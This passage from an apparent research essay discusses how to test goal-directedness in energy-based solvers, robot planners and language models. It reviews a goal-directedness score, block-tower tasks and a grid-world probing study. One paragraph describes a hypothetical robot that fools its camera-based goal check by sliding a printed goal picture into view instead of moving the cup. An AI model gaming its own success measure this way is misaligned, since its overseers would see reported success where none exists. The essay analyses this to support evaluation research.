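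By that definition, plain descent on a learned energy is the purest possible case, because the update uses only the energy's slope. The description in terms of motives fits less well. A Sudoku solver has no model of its own energy or of how to fool it. It also doesn't search all possible candidates, so it reaches only the errors that lie along its path of descent. Turner's worry about a search that seeks out the worst error anywhere applies much more to a planner that searches widely. Byrnes's point applies to that planner too, since nothing counts as an error by the planner's own energy.

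### A wrong answer with low energy

Turner's distinction suggests a further test. The researcher offers the system a state that has low energy but is bad by the outside standard, and sees whether the system takes it.

We can predict the result of plain descent because the update doesn't use the outside standard. Once the candidate enters the basin of the bad state, small enough steps will take it to that state.

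Suppose the energy is ¼(y² − 1)² + 0.1y and the correct answer is the minimum near y = 0.95, where the energy is about 0.10. Another minimum, near y = −1.05, has a lower energy of about −0.10, and a peak near y = 0.10 separates the two. Descent from y = 0.5 reaches the correct answer, while descent from y = 0 goes to the other minimum. The rise in energy kept the first run from reaching the worse answer, though the result may look like a refusal.

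In a trained network, the researcher uses a separate search to look for wrong answers with lower energy than the right one. If the search finds none, the researcher can create one by adding a dip to the energy at a wrong answer, although the result then applies to the altered energy. Some runs should start inside the wrong answer's basin, some near its edge, and some well outside it. If the puzzle has several solutions, a dip of the same size at a different correct answer is a useful control, because it shows whether the system treats the two dips alike.

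If the system takes the wrong answer, that supports the view that the energy function acts as a goal. If the system leaves it, something other than the energy is affecting the result, perhaps noise, a decoder or an update that doesn't follow the slope. A researcher would be wrong to read this as a sign of good values without finding the part of the system that made the difference.

A designer can add a separate check that overrules the energy function. For Sudoku, a short program can reject any finished grid that breaks the rules or changes the given digits, however low its energy. This works because the rules are exact. Nobody can write an equally exact check for "the cup is safely on the shelf", so a robot's check would have to be another learned evaluator, which would make errors of its own.

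Suppose a robot compares its camera view with a goal picture, and a printed copy of that picture is placed where the arm can slide it in front of the camera. If the world model predicts that this would produce a close match, and the search finds the necessary movements, the planner will choose them over moving the cup whenever their predicted energy is lower. The planner has no similar incentive to rewrite its own energy function. It scores predicted futures with its current function, so changing the function in a predicted future doesn't by itself improve that future's score.

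A robot might ignore the print only because its predictor was never trained on photographs. The researcher should therefore compute the predicted energy of the sliding movements before the run. If it is high, the robot does not expect those movements to achieve low energy, so its behaviour is evidence about its world model rather than its goal.

### Missing goals and missing abilities

Everitt and colleagues designed their evaluation of language models to separate these two explanations for failure. Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

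goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each block is 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with random errors whose standard deviation is 10% of the height. To estimate the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues had it measure a single block in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size for every block and always picks the two that seem tallest. The model's score is its gain over random pairs divided by the simulated builder's gain. If random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder 17.5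 cm and the model 16.5 cm, the score would be 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and noted that it should probably take several measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1, meaning nearly full use of their abilities, on a task that required planning and building two towers of similar height, although no model did that task perfectly. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully.

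Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method matters more here than the scores. The method assumes that a model understands how the small tasks fit together and tries at least as hard on them as on the large one. It measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief might take too few measurements because it was pursuing brevity instead.

The same comparison helps with a learned energy function. In Oarga and Du's eight-queens experiment, the search with two particles covered 72% of the distance from the average energy of random boards to that of correct ones. With 256 particles and the same energy function, it covered 95%, so the two-particle search fell short because its ability was limited, not because a goal was missing.

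### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with an examination of a language model's internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, to move one step at a time through a grid of open squares and walls to a goal square. They showed the model the whole grid as text because even leading models did badly when they could see only part of a grid, which would have made it hard to tell whether a model lacked the ability or the goal.

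The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. Arghal and colleagues made ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and openness, and ran the model ten times on each grid. The share of steps that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the most maze-like.

They then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure. We would expect this if the model were following the goal instead of a habit such as moving right, though finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none.

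When a locked door blocked the way, the model also fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps led towards it. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always override this association.

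Small networks, called probes, were trained to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, to find out what it represented. The best probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time. The decoded maps placed the goal and the model's own position less than two steps from the right squares on average, but often missed walls.

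These maps offered a way to tell a mistaken belief from a missing goal. If the model thinks the goal is one square to the left, a step that is wrong on the real grid may be right on its own map. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong steps were optimal on the decoded map. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so some wrong steps would be optimal even on an unrelated map. Overall, the model's steps also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded maps, at about 87% and 82.5%. Allowing several possible positions for the goal and the model improved the fit, but it also makes it easier for any step to count as optimal.

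Other probes could partly predict the model's upcoming moves. A probe identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned in text about what to do and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to predict from the activity before the reasoning than from the activity after it, but a probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

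A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues therefore also replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid with a different goal or starting position. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the chosen move. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where they had trained the probes, had no effect. They acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the decoded maps cause the model's behaviour.

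### What carries over to learned energies

Much of this design would work for an energy-based model, with some substitutions:

| In the grid-world study | In an energy-based model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the grid | Relabelling the digits of a Sudoku or transposing it | Yes |
| A useless key | A wrong answer with low energy | Yes, but plain descent must take it if it can reach it |
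| Shortest routes as the reference | Minima found by a separate solver | Only when the solver can find them |
| Probing for the goal's position | Computing the energy directly | A probe is unnecessary |
| Decoding the model's map | Decoding a planner's representation of the world | For planners, but hardly for puzzle solvers |
| Replacing internal activity | Changing the state or the energy | Yes, and more easily |

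Scoring each move against a shortest route doesn't transfer well to descent, because a downhill step isn't a choice among a few actions, and a run can take an indirect path and still end at the minimum. The endpoint and its energy are better measures. Comparing results before and after reasoning corresponds only loosely to comparing early and late descent steps, because those steps produce no text for the model to reason with.

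The largest difference is in the causal evidence. Nobody wrote down the quantity that selects the language model's moves, so Arghal and colleagues had to look for traces of it and then try to show that those traces affected the moves. In an energy-based model, a researcher can reverse the energy's slope or swap in the energy of another problem and see where the run ends.

Testing a planner requires both kinds of method. The researcher can compute its energy exactly, but the energy applies to predicted states, which may be wrong in ways that only a decoded map would reveal. When a robot using such a planner fails, the researcher can check whether the actions it chose had the lowest predicted energy among those available, and whether the predicted future matched what the camera later showed. If the actions did have the lowest predicted energy but the predictions were wrong, the failure is not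 evidence against the view that the energy acts as a goal.
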